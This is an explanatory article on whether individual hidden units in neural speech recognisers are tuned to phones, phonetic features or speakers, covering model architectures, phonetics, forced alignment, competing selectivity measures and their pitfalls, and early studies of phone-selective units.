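# Phone-selective and speaker-selective hidden units in neural speech recognition models

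## Phones, speakers and hidden units in a speech recogniser

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), recognisers built around a neural network had overtaken the older, purely statistical ones by 2012. Such a network has layers of hidden units, often thousands of units in all, between the sound that enters and the text that comes out. Engineers do not decide in advance what each unit will respond to. Some researchers have examined the units one at a time and reported some that respond to a single speech sound, to a class of sounds such as nasals, or to one kind of voice. Others have examined whole layers and found the same information spread over many units.

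### One word on its way through a network

Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds to say "dinner" into a microphone. The recogniser is DeepSpeech2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the version that Belinkov and Glass (2017) analysed layer by layer in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements taken 16,000 times per second, so this word comes to 6,400 numbers. The recogniser first cuts the waveform into overlapping 20-millisecond windows, called frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes the strength of 161 frequencies in each. The word fills about 40 frames, which together form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Many other recognisers use 25-millisecond windows and sum the frequencies into 80 or 128 bands, spaced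 to match human hearing.

Two convolutional layers come next. Each slides small learned filters along its input two steps at a time, so the 40 frames shrink to 20 and then to 10 time steps. Seven recurrent layers follow, each with 1,760 units. A recurrent layer's output at one step depends on the layer below and on its own output at neighbouring steps. These layers run both forwards and backwards, so their outputs at the step where the [n] falls can reflect the vowels on either side of it.

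A hidden unit is one coordinate of such a layer's output. For "dinner", each of the 1,760 units in the third recurrent layer outputs ten numbers, one per time step. None is below zero because the layer's last operation replaces negative values with zero. Researchers base all their claims about tuned units on lists of numbers like these, collected over thousands of recorded sentences.

The final layer turns the 1,760 numbers at each step into probabilities for 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". The most probable symbols for the ten steps might run d, i, i, n, blank, n, e, r, r, blank. A fixed rule merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, which leaves "dinner". The blank between the two n's keeps them separate. Jurafsky and Martin use the same word to show that a rule that only merged repeats would produce "diner".

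### Networks trained on phones and networks trained on text

DeepSpeech2 is an end-to-end recogniser: one network maps audio to letters, and transcripts are its only supervision. Many different ten-step sequences collapse to "dinner", and nobody tells the network which is right. Its training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), gets round this by adding up the probabilities of all of them:

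$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \in B^{-1}(Y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here X is the audio, Y is the transcript, T is the number of time steps, and h_t is the top layer's activity at step t. B is the collapsing rule, so the sum includes every symbol sequence A that B turns into Y. Training adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct transcript.

The other common end-to-end design is the encoder-decoder, which OpenAI's Whisper uses. An encoder converts the frames into a sequence of hidden vectors. A decoder then generates the text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the encoder's output and the text so far. The probability of a transcript is the product of p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, X) over its pieces y_i. The decoder therefore learns which letters and words tend to follow one another. CTC does not learn this directly, because it treats the symbols at different steps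 as independent given the audio.

*End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), describes the classical design of older recognisers, in which an acoustic model scores short slices of audio against speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary links sounds to words, and a separate language model scores word sequences. Where the acoustic model is a neural network, engineers commonly train it frame by frame. Each of the 40 frames of "dinner" is labelled with its sound, or a subdivision of that sound, and the training loss at each frame is −log p(correct label).

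This difference affects how much can be concluded from a phone-tuned unit. An acoustic model has output units for speech sounds, and training directly pushes its hidden layers to separate those sounds, so tuned hidden units there are interesting but not very surprising. An end-to-end recogniser would have to learn to represent speech sounds on its own, as a useful step towards predicting letters. Belinkov and Glass thought this likely because English spelling is a poor guide to sound. For example, a network that transcribes "bought" has to output a g even though the audio contains no [g].

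Some of the relevant studies used networks of neither type. HuBERT, for instance, is a self-supervised model trained on untranscribed audio with stretches hidden, to predict which of 100 (later 500) automatically formed clusters of sound belongs in the gap. It becomes a recogniser only after further training on transcripts. Other networks learn to match spoken captions to pictures. Findings from these networks apply to recognisers only by analogy, though the analogy is closer for HuBERT, which many engineers use as the starting point for a recogniser.

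### Phones, phonemes and phonetic features

A phone is a speech sound as a speaker produces it, written in square brackets. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a particular language, written between slashes. "Pat" and "bat" are different words, so /p/ and /b/ are different phonemes of English. Most Americans pronounce the "t" in "water" as a quick tap of the tongue, quite unlike the [t] that begins "tea". Swapping one for the other makes the accent sound odd but doesn't produce a different word, so the two phones belong to one phoneme, /t/.

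Phonetic features are the properties that classify phones by how the mouth and throat make them. The main features for consonants are voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate), place (where the airflow narrows) and manner (how it narrows). Vowels differ mainly in tongue position. The table uses the plain-letter symbols standard in this research, and its descriptions are based on the phonetics chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

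| Phone | As in | Voicing | Place or tongue position | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | parsley | voiceless | labial (lips) | stop |
| [b] | bay | voiced | labial | stop |
| [m] | mint | voiced | labial | nasal |
| [d] | dill | voiced | alveolar (ridge behind the teeth) | stop |
| [s] | soup | voiceless | alveolar | fricative |
| [z] | eggs | voiced | alveolar | fricative |
| [sh] | squash | voiceless | palato-alveolar (behind the ridge) | fricative |
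| [iy] | tea | voiced | high, front | vowel |

[s] and [z] differ only in voicing, and [b] and [m] differ only in manner of articulation. A unit that responds to [s], [z] and [sh] alike is tuned to fricatives, but an experimenter who compared [s] only with vowels could easily mistake it for an [s] unit.

Phonetic features also leave visible marks in the spectrogram. A stop appears as a short near-silence followed by a burst, and a fricative appears as irregular noise. A vowel appears as dark bands called formants, the frequencies that the shape of the mouth amplifies. In one woman's recording of "she just had a baby", the first two formants lie at 540 and 2,581 hertz for [iy] and at about 930 and 1,860 hertz for the [ae] of "had". Because these marks are in the input, a unit whose activity tracks a phonetic feature may be responding to something as simple as high-frequency hiss.

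### Where the frame labels come from

Training an acoustic model on phones, or checking any network's units against phones, requires a phone label for each frame. Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers mostly rely on forced alignment. An alignment program looks up each word of a recording's transcript in a pronunciation dictionary, joins the phones into a sequence, and uses an acoustic model to place the phone boundaries where the sequence best fits the recording. Each frame then gets the label of the phone whose boundaries it falls between.

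An acoustic model's training labels come from an alignment that itself requires an acoustic model, so engineers start with a simpler one. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual sequence, in which a statistical model without a neural network produces the first frame labels and the network then trains on them.

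An end-to-end recogniser doesn't need frame-by-frame phone labels for training. Letters would be awkward frame labels. Prabhavalkar and colleagues give the example of "knife", whose three phonemes can each be matched to a stretch of audio, while the silent k has no obvious frames. But a researcher still needs phone labels to test whether the trained network's units follow phones. Researchers often use TIMIT, in which 630 speakers of American English read ten sentences each. Annotators labelled its phones by hand and corrected the automatically placed boundaries.

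In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic phone labels produced by the most widely used aligner. Its phone boundaries were on average 12 milliseconds from the hand-corrected ones in TIMIT and 14 milliseconds in Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous American speech. These errors are a little over one frame long. TIMIT has about 90 milliseconds of audio per phone, or nine frames, so the errors affect the labels at the edges of a typical phone but not in its middle. They matter more for very short phones and for networks that lower the time resolution. DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers, for example, take one step every 40 milliseconds, roughly two per phone.

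The dictionary is less reliable. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that speakers in Buckeye departed from the standard pronunciation in 58.7% of words. In the same paper, aligners given the correct words had phone error rates of 26 to 36% on clean recordings, measured against hand transcriptions. Part of that error reflects differences of convention, such as whether the silence before a [b] counts as a separate unit. Even so, a "phone" label from an aligner often names the sound listed in the dictionary, which makes it closer to a phoneme. That may be one reason so many papers use the two words interchangeably.

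### One phone, many speakers

The vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube, and a longer tube resonates at lower frequencies. *Adults' Perception of Children's Vowel Production* puts the average distance from vocal folds to lips at 14 to 14.5 centimetres in women and 17 to 18 in men. If nothing else differed, a typical woman's formants would be a little over 20% higher than a typical man's for every vowel. *A practical guide to calculating vocal tract length and scale-invariant formant patterns* illustrates the effect with two synthetic speakers whose difference in tract length is exaggerated. Shortening the tract from 21 to 14 centimetres raises all the formants by 50%. Accent, age and neighbouring sounds also cause variation.

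As a result, different vowels can overlap across speakers. *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?* gives the example of one person's vowel in "heed" having the same first two formants as another person's vowel in "hid". The transcript of "heed" is the same whoever says it, and training rewards a recogniser only for the transcript, so it favours discarding differences between speakers.

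A recogniser may also benefit from keeping some speaker information through its early layers, because an estimate of the speaker's vocal tract would help to identify a vowel whose formants are ambiguous. One long-standing proposal is that human listeners calibrate on a talker's most extreme vowels and judge the rest against those. Classical systems do something comparable, and the Montreal aligner's training includes stages that adapt the model to each speaker. A neural recogniser could plausibly carry speaker information in its early layers and less of it near the output, although the training objective does not guarantee that pattern.

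### Ways of looking inside

The most direct method is to record a single unit's activity over many labelled frames and measure how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. This difference is the unit's selectivity, whatever formula is used to calculate it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activity to predict a property such as the phone or the speaker's gender. Belinkov and Glass froze DeepSpeech2, fed one layer's output at each time step into a classifier with 500 hidden units, and counted how often it picked the right phone out of 60. A high score shows that the classifier can extract the information from the layer, but not whether the recogniser uses it.

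Population-level methods, such as probing and clustering, analyse all the units of a layer together. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, also used representational similarity analysis, which involves no classifier at the level of single frames. It measures how similar a layer's activity is for pairs of frames, and tests whether pairs with the same phone label are more similar than pairs with different labels.

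In an ablation, the experimenter sets a unit or group of units to zero or another constant and then measures the network's errors. The measure is often the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the errors do not change, the network did not depend on the ablated units for that test, however selective they looked.

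A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. If h is the list of all the layer's unit values at one time step, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j \, d_j$$

where b is a constant offset, each d_j is a direction (a fixed list of weights, one per unit) and f_j is the strength of feature j, zero for nearly all features at any given moment. A direction can pick out a phone when no single unit does. Imagine two units whose values are 1 and 1 for [s], 1 and 0 for [z], and 0 and 1 for [sh]. Neither unit separates [s] from both of the others, but their sum does, at 2 against 1.

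Chrupała and colleagues noted in 2020 that some studies of language and speech networks track the responses of single neurons or groups of neurons, while more studies examine what a representation as a whole encodes. These two approaches have led to three views of how a speech network encodes information about phones and speakers. The first is that single hidden units are tuned to particular phones, phonetic features or kinds of speaker. The second is that the information is spread over the whole layer and can be recovered only from the joint activity of many units. The third is that it is encoded in small sets of units, or in learned directions that do not coincide with any single unit.

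## How a hidden unit is scored as selective

Whether a unit counts as tuned to a phone depends partly on the formula used to score it. Most formulas start from the unit's average response to each class of sound. For example, a hypothetical unit might have mean responses of 0.80 to /s/, 0.62 to /z/, 0.58 to /sh/, 0.40 to /f/, 0.30 to /t/ and 0.05 to /a/. It responds most to hissing sounds, especially /s/, but its selectivity for /s/ differs greatly between the usual measures.

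### Counting weaker responses

The phoneme selectivity index (PSI) comes from brain recordings. In *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, Mesgarani and colleagues (2014) played 500 sentences from 400 speakers to six epilepsy patients whose surgeons had placed dense electrode arrays on the surface of the brain. For each electrode over the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes speech sounds, the team averaged the activity for each of 33 English phonemes. One electrode responded strongly to /p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/ and /g/, another to /s/, /sh/ and /z/, and another to the nasals.

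For one electrode and one phoneme, their PSI is the number of other phonemes whose responses a rank-sum test can tell apart from the response to that phoneme (at P < 0.01). It runs from 0 to 32. Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020), in *EARSHOT*, adapted it to the 512 hidden units of a network that maps spoken words to codes for their meanings. They replaced the test with a fixed margin θ:

$$\mathrm{PSI}_j(p) = \#\{\, q \neq p \;:\; m_j(p) - m_j(q) > \theta \,\}$$

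Here m_j(p) is the mean response of unit j to phoneme p, and # means "the number of". The invented unit scores as follows at two margins, the first of which was used for EARSHOT.

| | /s/ | /z/ | /sh/ | /f/ | /t/ | /a/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| PSI, θ = 0.15 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PSI, θ = 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the smaller margin, the unit's PSI for /s/ is 5 out of a possible 5. At the larger margin, its responses to /z/ and /sh/ are too close to its response to /s/ to count, so the score drops to 3.

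A unit can have a high PSI for several phonemes at once. An electrode that responded equally to the six stops and weakly to the other 27 phonemes would have a PSI of 27 for each stop. Mesgarani's lecture slides *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech* reproduce an acoustic-model analysis that counted a node as selective for a phoneme if its PSI for that phoneme was 25 or more. Under that rule, a node with this response pattern would count as selective for all six stops. Most of the electrodes in the 2014 recordings were selective for groups of phonemes.

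For this reason both teams also scored features. Mesgarani and colleagues redrew their PSI array with 14 phonetic features in place of the phonemes, and Magnuson and colleagues named their version the feature selectivity index (FSI). The calculation is the same, except that each mean response is taken over all the sounds that have a feature, such as every voiced sound. A sound can have several features, which makes the result harder to interpret. The invented unit averages 0.60 over the four fricatives and 0.57 over the three alveolar sounds /s/, /z/ and /t/. No sensible margin separates these averages, because /s/ and /z/ belong to both groups.

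An electrode also pools many neurons, so it is not biologically equivalent to a hidden unit. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports recordings from 685 individual neurons in the same region. Each recording site had a dominant speech feature, but a substantial proportion of its neurons encoded other features.

### Ratios and detection scores

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity is a ratio:

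$$\frac{m_{\max} - m_{\mathrm{rest}}}{m_{\max} + m_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

Here m_max is the unit's highest class mean, and m_rest is the average of its means for all the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took the formula from neuroscience and applied it to image classifiers. The score is 0 for a unit with the same mean for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. The invented unit has m_rest = 0.39, so its score is 0.41/1.19, or about 0.34. It responds about twice as strongly to /s/ as to the average of the other phonemes. That average gives each phoneme equal weight. If it were taken over frames instead, and /a/ filled half of the remaining frames, m_rest would fall to 0.26 and the score would rise to 0.51 with no change in the unit.

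Rescaling or shifting a unit's responses also affects the ratio and the PSI differently. Dividing all six responses by ten leaves the ratio at 0.34 but reduces the PSI to zero, because no gap then reaches 0.15. Adding 0.5 to all six lowers the ratio to 0.19 but does not change the PSI. Units in different layers often differ in scale or offset, so a comparison between layers can partly reflect the size of their outputs.

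Neither formula shows how well one could detect /s/ by watching the unit. For that, the researcher picks an activation threshold and says that the unit "fires" above it. Suppose /s/ fills 5% of frames, and the unit fires on 80% of those and on 10% of all others. The 80% is its recall, or hit rate. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on /s/:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.040}{0.135} \approx 0.30$$

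About 70% of the unit's firings are false alarms because frames of other sounds outnumber /s/ frames by 19 to 1. On a test set in which half the frames were /s/, the same unit would have a precision of 89%.

Unlike precision and recall, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random /s/ frame gets a higher activation than a random frame of any other kind, so 0.5 is chance. The one threshold given here provides only one point on the curve, but the area under straight lines from that point to the curve's two endpoints is 0.85. This figure sounds much better than 30%, although both describe the same behaviour.

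The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.43 for the invented unit. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders on speech models, uses F1 to label features. It tries thresholds across a feature's range and attaches the label if any of them gives an F1 above 0.5. The invented unit would not get the label at the threshold used above, but it might at a stricter one.

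Researchers can also label a unit by the inputs that activate it most. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes a numerical version for image networks. It weights the class labels of a unit's top images by activation to compute an index, which is near 1 if one class dominates. The method is quick and easy to illustrate. But the hundred frames that most strongly activate the invented unit might all be /s/, and someone who looked only at those would miss its false alarms at lower activations. Researchers can also rank units by the weights that a trained probe gives them, but this measures how useful a unit is alongside the others rather than its tuning on its own.

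### Measures that disagree about the same units

Vision researchers were the first to study disagreements of this kind. A 2020 comparison scored a large set of units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, using precision, mean-activity selectivity, human judgements of synthetic images that strongly activate a unit, and several other measures. The measures gave different estimates of selectivity. Because different groups had relied on different measures, they had also reached different conclusions about when networks learn object-selective units and whether those units matter. Speech researchers use some of the same formulas.

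Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, ran a similar comparison of selectivity measures on an image network trained to recognise both faces and objects. A face selectivity index (also abbreviated FSI) marked up to 20% of units in a layer as face-selective, using a cut-off of 0.3, which corresponds to a response roughly twice as strong to faces as to objects. A rank-sum test, a set of t-tests and a standardised difference of means each marked 3% at most. When Lado and Dobs pooled the units into whole filters, however, the standardised difference marked the largest share, up to 35%. They then picked 96 filters by each measure and trained classifiers to identify faces from the filters' activity. Accuracy was nearly the same for all the measures.

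*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the measures themselves on units from vision and language models. It corrupts the class labels by either deleting half of the positive labels at random or adding as many again at random. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five of the 18 tested reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

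Precision, in the sense used above, never fell when they added labels. (Their paper swaps the usual names and calls it recall.) A unit that fires only on [s] has perfect precision for [s], for "fricative" and for "consonant", so precision alone cannot show which description is right. When they deleted labels, the usual unit AUC, which they call inverse AUC, fell noticeably for only 53% of units, and the difference in means for only 60%. Deleting half of the /s/ labels would halve the invented unit's precision but lower its AUC only from 0.85 to 0.84. A unit that responds to all fricatives can therefore have a high AUC for [s] alone.

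Oikarinen and colleagues traced most of the failures to rare classes. When a class covered more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except precision handled the added labels correctly. This matters for speech because the average phone in a set of 40 fills only 2.5% of the frames.

One defence of the older measures is that researchers designed them for different questions. Morcos and colleagues wrote that their index measures how well a unit separates classes, and that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Their data support this, because batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activity, lowered the selectivity of units in an image classifier but raised the mutual information between the units and the classes.

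A low selectivity score is not evidence that a unit lacks phone information, and a high AUC may be enough to show that the information is present. But a high AUC is weaker support for calling the unit a "detector", which implies that it fires on most examples of a phone and on little else. The invented unit fires on most examples of its phone, but also on much else.

### Choices within a measure

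Two researchers can use the same index and still get different answers from the same unit, because each index leaves several decisions open.

Magnuson and colleagues replaced the significance test with a fixed margin because very small differences easily reached significance. Suppose the unit's responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each phoneme. With 100 examples per phoneme, the standard error of a difference between two means is about 0.028, and the gap of 0.04 between /z/ and /sh/ could easily be chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.0028 and the same gap is 14 standard errors wide. A PSI based on a test therefore tends to rise with the size of the recording, and treating neighbouring frames as independent examples makes this worse. A fixed margin avoids the problem, but Magnuson and colleagues chose the EARSHOT margin that made selectivity about as sparse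 as in the human data, so the match in sparseness is not itself a finding.

The threshold for counting a unit as active can be relative. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied self-supervised models, not recognisers. They counted a unit as active in a frame if its activation was in the layer's top 1%, or about 31 units in a layer of 3,072. They linked a unit to a phone if it was active in more than 1% of that phone's frames, the rate expected by chance. Because this second threshold is very low, they assigned a unit to a group such as "female speakers" only if it passed the threshold for at least 80% of phones in that group and for less than 80% in every other group. A unit that passed for 80% of phones from women and 75% from men would still count as a female unit.

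A selectivity score can use a unit's signed activation or its absolute value. The choice makes no difference for the recurrent layers of DeepSpeech2, which never output values below zero. Many other networks have units that go negative, and both Lin and colleagues and Magnuson and colleagues took absolute values. A unit at −0.6 for /s/ and 0 for everything else then counts as strongly tuned to /s/, whereas with signed values /s/ would be its weakest phoneme. But if a unit is at +0.6 for /s/ and −0.6 for /m/, the absolute score treats the two phonemes as equal even though the unit's signed activation separates them perfectly.

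If a unit's values can be negative, its score can exceed 1, the intended maximum. For example, a unit with a mean of 0.30 for its best class and −0.20 for the rest would score 0.50/0.10, or 5. This problem does not arise for Morcos and colleagues, who used units that cannot go negative. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, a study of the visual system, uses a similar ratio for pairs of stimuli and sets scores above 1 to 1 and scores below −1 to −1. It also treats a score above 0.8 as highly selective and one below 0.6 as non-selective. By those thresholds, the invented unit is highly selective for /s/ against /a/, at 0.88, and non-selective for /s/ against /z/, at 0.13.

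Mesgarani and colleagues averaged responses over a 50-millisecond window centred 150 milliseconds after a phoneme began, since the cortex takes time to respond. Magnuson and colleagues used the first 60 milliseconds, where most of their units peaked. In many networks, using the cortical window would link a unit's response to the wrong phone, because phones last about 90 milliseconds and the speaker is usually on the next one by then. Even in people, no single window is right. *Dynamic Encoding of Acoustic Features in Neural Responses to Continuous Speech* (Khalighinejad, Cruzatto da Silva and Mesgarani, 2017) reports that one phoneme produces several distinguishable responses in scalp recordings, from 50 to 400 milliseconds after onset, and that these carry information about both the phoneme and the speaker.

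The EARSHOT scores come from isolated two-phoneme sequences, averaged over all possible second phonemes. This balances the neighbouring phonemes, which are unevenly distributed in running speech. For example, English [t] often follows [s], as in "stop". Mesgarani's slides show a node selective for /t/ that also responds to a preceding sibilant. A long window would make such a node look more tuned to /t/ than it is.

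A phone's position in the word also complicates scoring. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) reports that the change in cortical activity from one phoneme to the next shrinks through the word (rank correlation −0.38), and that later phonemes are also more predictable. A network with the same pattern would respond weakly to [ng] on average simply because no English word begins with it. Using isolated syllables removes the difference in word position but puts silence before every first sound. *The Encoding of Speech Sounds in the Superior Temporal Gyrus* (Yi, Leonard and Chang, 2019) reports that part of this brain region responds to any sound that starts after at least 200 milliseconds of silence, whether or not it is speech.

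### Acoustic cues that pass for phones or speakers

Under any of these choices, a unit that scores as phone-selective could just be responding to high-frequency hiss or some other property of the sound. A unit that responds to hiss would score well for [s], but it might respond just as strongly to the hiss of a leaking pipe.

In the original PSI study, Mesgarani and colleagues fitted each electrode with a linear filter that predicts its activity from the spectrogram. Electrodes whose activity was predicted better tended to have a higher average PSI, with a correlation of 0.88. The filters also resembled the average spectrograms of the phonemes that the electrodes preferred. The researchers concluded that selectivity for phonetic features results from tuning to acoustic cues. Some of that tuning was more complex than a preference for one frequency band. Single sites combined the first two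 formants of vowels, and some responded in a sharply non-linear way to the delay between a stop's release and the start of voicing, which distinguishes [b] from [p].

PSI can detect phone selectivity in a network that does not recognise speech. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes a network trained to represent its input economically. Units in its higher layers had strong PSI scores for subsets of phonemes, although the lowest layers showed no distinctive selectivity. Finding a phone-selective unit in a recogniser therefore does not by itself show that the selectivity came from learning to recognise words.

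One control is to measure sensitivity to the same cue in different classes of phone. Mesgarani and colleagues measured how each electrode's response varied with spectral peak, duration and the second formant of the next vowel, separately for stops and for fricatives. The two sets of values correlated at 0.70 to 0.87 across electrodes. So an electrode sensitive to a high spectral peak in [s] was usually sensitive to one in [t] too, which suggests that the electrodes were responding to the acoustic property rather than to particular phones.

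Another approach is to compare acoustic and phonetic descriptions as predictors. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, did this with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 24 people who listened to an hour-long story. Adding phonetic features to a spectrogram raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by 0.0093. Adding only the phonemes' start times, without their identities, raised it by 0.0081. A purely acoustic measure of rising energy in each frequency band predicted the responses better than the phonetic features did. Most of the apparent phonetic effect was therefore a response to the onset of sounds. A researcher can run the same regression on a hidden unit and call it phone-tuned only if adding phone labels to the acoustic predictors improves the prediction.

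This control covers only the acoustic properties that researchers thought to include. *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts* (2025), a review, accepts such critiques as justified for that reason, though it still favours a central role for phonological processing in the brain. Researchers can run experiments on networks that they cannot run on patients. For example, they can play a network noise with the spectrum of [s], or hundreds of speakers saying the same vowel. They can also score an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Lado and Dobs note that researchers have found category-selective units in untrained image networks, where the selectivity can only reflect the input and the architecture.

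Scoring speaker units requires the same care, because a speaker's gender is a good guide to their average pitch. Lin and colleagues found substantial overlap between the gender units and pitch units in the first layer of one of their models. Yi and colleagues describe separate sites in the human superior temporal gyrus for absolute pitch and for pitch relative to the speaker's range. Only a unit that responds to absolute pitch is likely to be mistaken for a gender unit. To separate gender from pitch, an experimenter can compare women and men whose voices have the same pitch. If a unit still responds differently to the two groups, it may be following formants, which the experimenter can test by shifting a recording's formants without changing its pitch.

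## Phone-tuned units in networks trained on phone labels

Reports of hidden units tuned to speech sounds go back to the 1980s, when networks were small enough for researchers to inspect every unit. *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (Elman and Zipser, 1988) described networks that learned to label nine syllables ([ba], [bi], [bu] and the same vowels after [d] and [g]), all spoken by one man. In one version, each syllable was split into a consonant portion and a vowel portion, and the network had to learn an arbitrary nine-digit binary code for each of the 18 resulting sound types. One of its six hidden units was on for all nine consonant portions and off for all nine vowel portions. Another was on only for the [d] of [da], [di] and [du], although the sound of a [d] changes a good deal with the vowel after it and nothing in the training marked those three sounds as related.

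Other units were harder to describe. One was on for both [g] and the vowel [i], and only the state of the consonant unit distinguished the two. Researchers now call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several distinct kinds of input. When Elman and Zipser retrained their syllable networks from new random weights, the units divided up the sounds differently each time. Some patterns recurred, but no unit ever represented [u] alone.

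Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, trained a separate network for each of three Japanese speakers to tell /b/, /d/ and /g/ apart. The networks correctly identified 98.5% of new examples on average, against 93.7% for the best version of the standard statistical method. The first hidden layer had eight units that slid along the recording, each taking in 30 milliseconds at a time. For the syllable /do/, one unit fired strongly just after the vowel began, and its weights matched a second formant that moves from about 1,600 hertz. For /da/, a different unit fired, and its weights matched a nearly steady second formant starting at about 1,800 hertz. The later layers classified both patterns as /d/. These observations come from a handful of example recordings and a diagram of the weights, so they don't show how reliably the units respond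 this way.

Plaut and Hinton saw a similar division of labour among the hidden units of a network that learned to distinguish artificial formant-like patterns in noise. They called these units an "ecology" of feature detectors that complement one another.

### Scoring an acoustic model node by node

Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, applied the methods used in the brain recordings to a larger acoustic model. It had five hidden layers of 256 nodes, and a sigmoid function kept each node's output between 0 and 1. At each step, the network received 11 frames of frequency-band energies and their rates of change, covering a little over a tenth of a second of speech. The output layer had 41 nodes, one for each phone class. The researchers trained the network on newspaper sentences read aloud and tested it on TIMIT.

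They calculated the phoneme selectivity index (PSI) of every node for every phoneme. They then used these scores to cluster nodes that were selective for similar phonemes, and to cluster phonemes that had high scores at similar nodes. They also repeated the scoring with phonetic features in place of phonemes.

Nodes in all five layers showed strong selectivity for phonetic features. Selectivity for manner and place was already present in the first hidden layer and became more explicit in the deeper ones. Mesgarani's lecture slides give three examples of individual nodes:

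| Phonemes that activate the node | What they share |
|---|---|
| /p/, /b/, /t/, /d/, /k/, /g/, /ch/, /jh/ | a complete closure of the airflow |
| /p/, /t/, /k/, /ch/ | a complete closure, without voicing |
| /p/, /b/, /m/, /f/, /v/ | made with the lips |

None of these nodes responds to only one phone. The third responds to a nasal as well as stops and fricatives, which sound quite different from one another, so it is not simply tuned to one broad type of sound. However, sounds made with the lips share acoustic traits, and a node could respond to those.

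### Several nodes for one phone

A node's PSI for /t/ depends on its average response to all the /t/s in the recordings, which can hide large differences between examples. For each phoneme, Nagamine and colleagues therefore took all the nodes with a PSI of at least 25, recorded how strongly each node responded to each example, and grouped the examples that produced similar responses.

In the first hidden layer, the researchers compared two of the resulting groups of /t/, one in which a sibilant such as /s/ generally came just before the /t/, as in "stop", and one in which it did not. They then looked at three /t/-selective nodes. Node 83 responded to the preceding sibilant as well as to the /t/, because it was tuned to alveolar consonants with a lot of high-frequency energy. Nodes 135 and 65 responded only to the /t/ itself. Node 135 was also tuned to other high-frequency stops, and node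 65 to affricates (such as /ch/) and sibilants made further back in the mouth (such as /sh/). Only /t/ fits all three descriptions, so activity in all three nodes points to /t/, while activity in just one leaves several phones possible.

From such cases Nagamine and colleagues concluded that nodes with similar feature selectivity respond to different exemplars of the feature, and that each becomes tuned to "a particular acoustic manifestation" of it. A short calculation shows why a node of this kind cannot represent the whole phone. Suppose that a quarter of /t/ frames follow a sibilant, and that a node fires on 90% of those and on 10% of the others. Its recall for /t/ is

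$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

The node does not fire on 70% of /t/ frames, but it could still have a high PSI for /t/ if its average response to most other phonemes is clearly lower. A second node might have the opposite pattern, firing on 10% of the /t/ frames after a sibilant and on 90% of the others. If the two nodes fire independently within each context, at least one is active on 91% of all /t/ frames. A node in the next layer with positive weights from both could therefore respond to /t/ in either context.

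A network can have many /t/-selective nodes without any single node representing /t/. Each node detects one acoustic variant, and a group of nodes together represents the phone category. According to Mesgarani, this is how the network handles variation between speakers and contexts, with different nodes explicitly modeling the variants and later layers combining them. Waibel and colleagues had described the same arrangement on a very small scale, with one unit for the formant of /do/ and another for that of /da/.

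### How deeper layers sharpen the tuning

If the first layer has nodes for manner and place of articulation, later layers must add something else. In *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2016) measured how well a linear formula could reproduce the nodes' responses. They treated the error as the nonlinear part, which grew with depth. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that phones were easier to separate in deeper layers.

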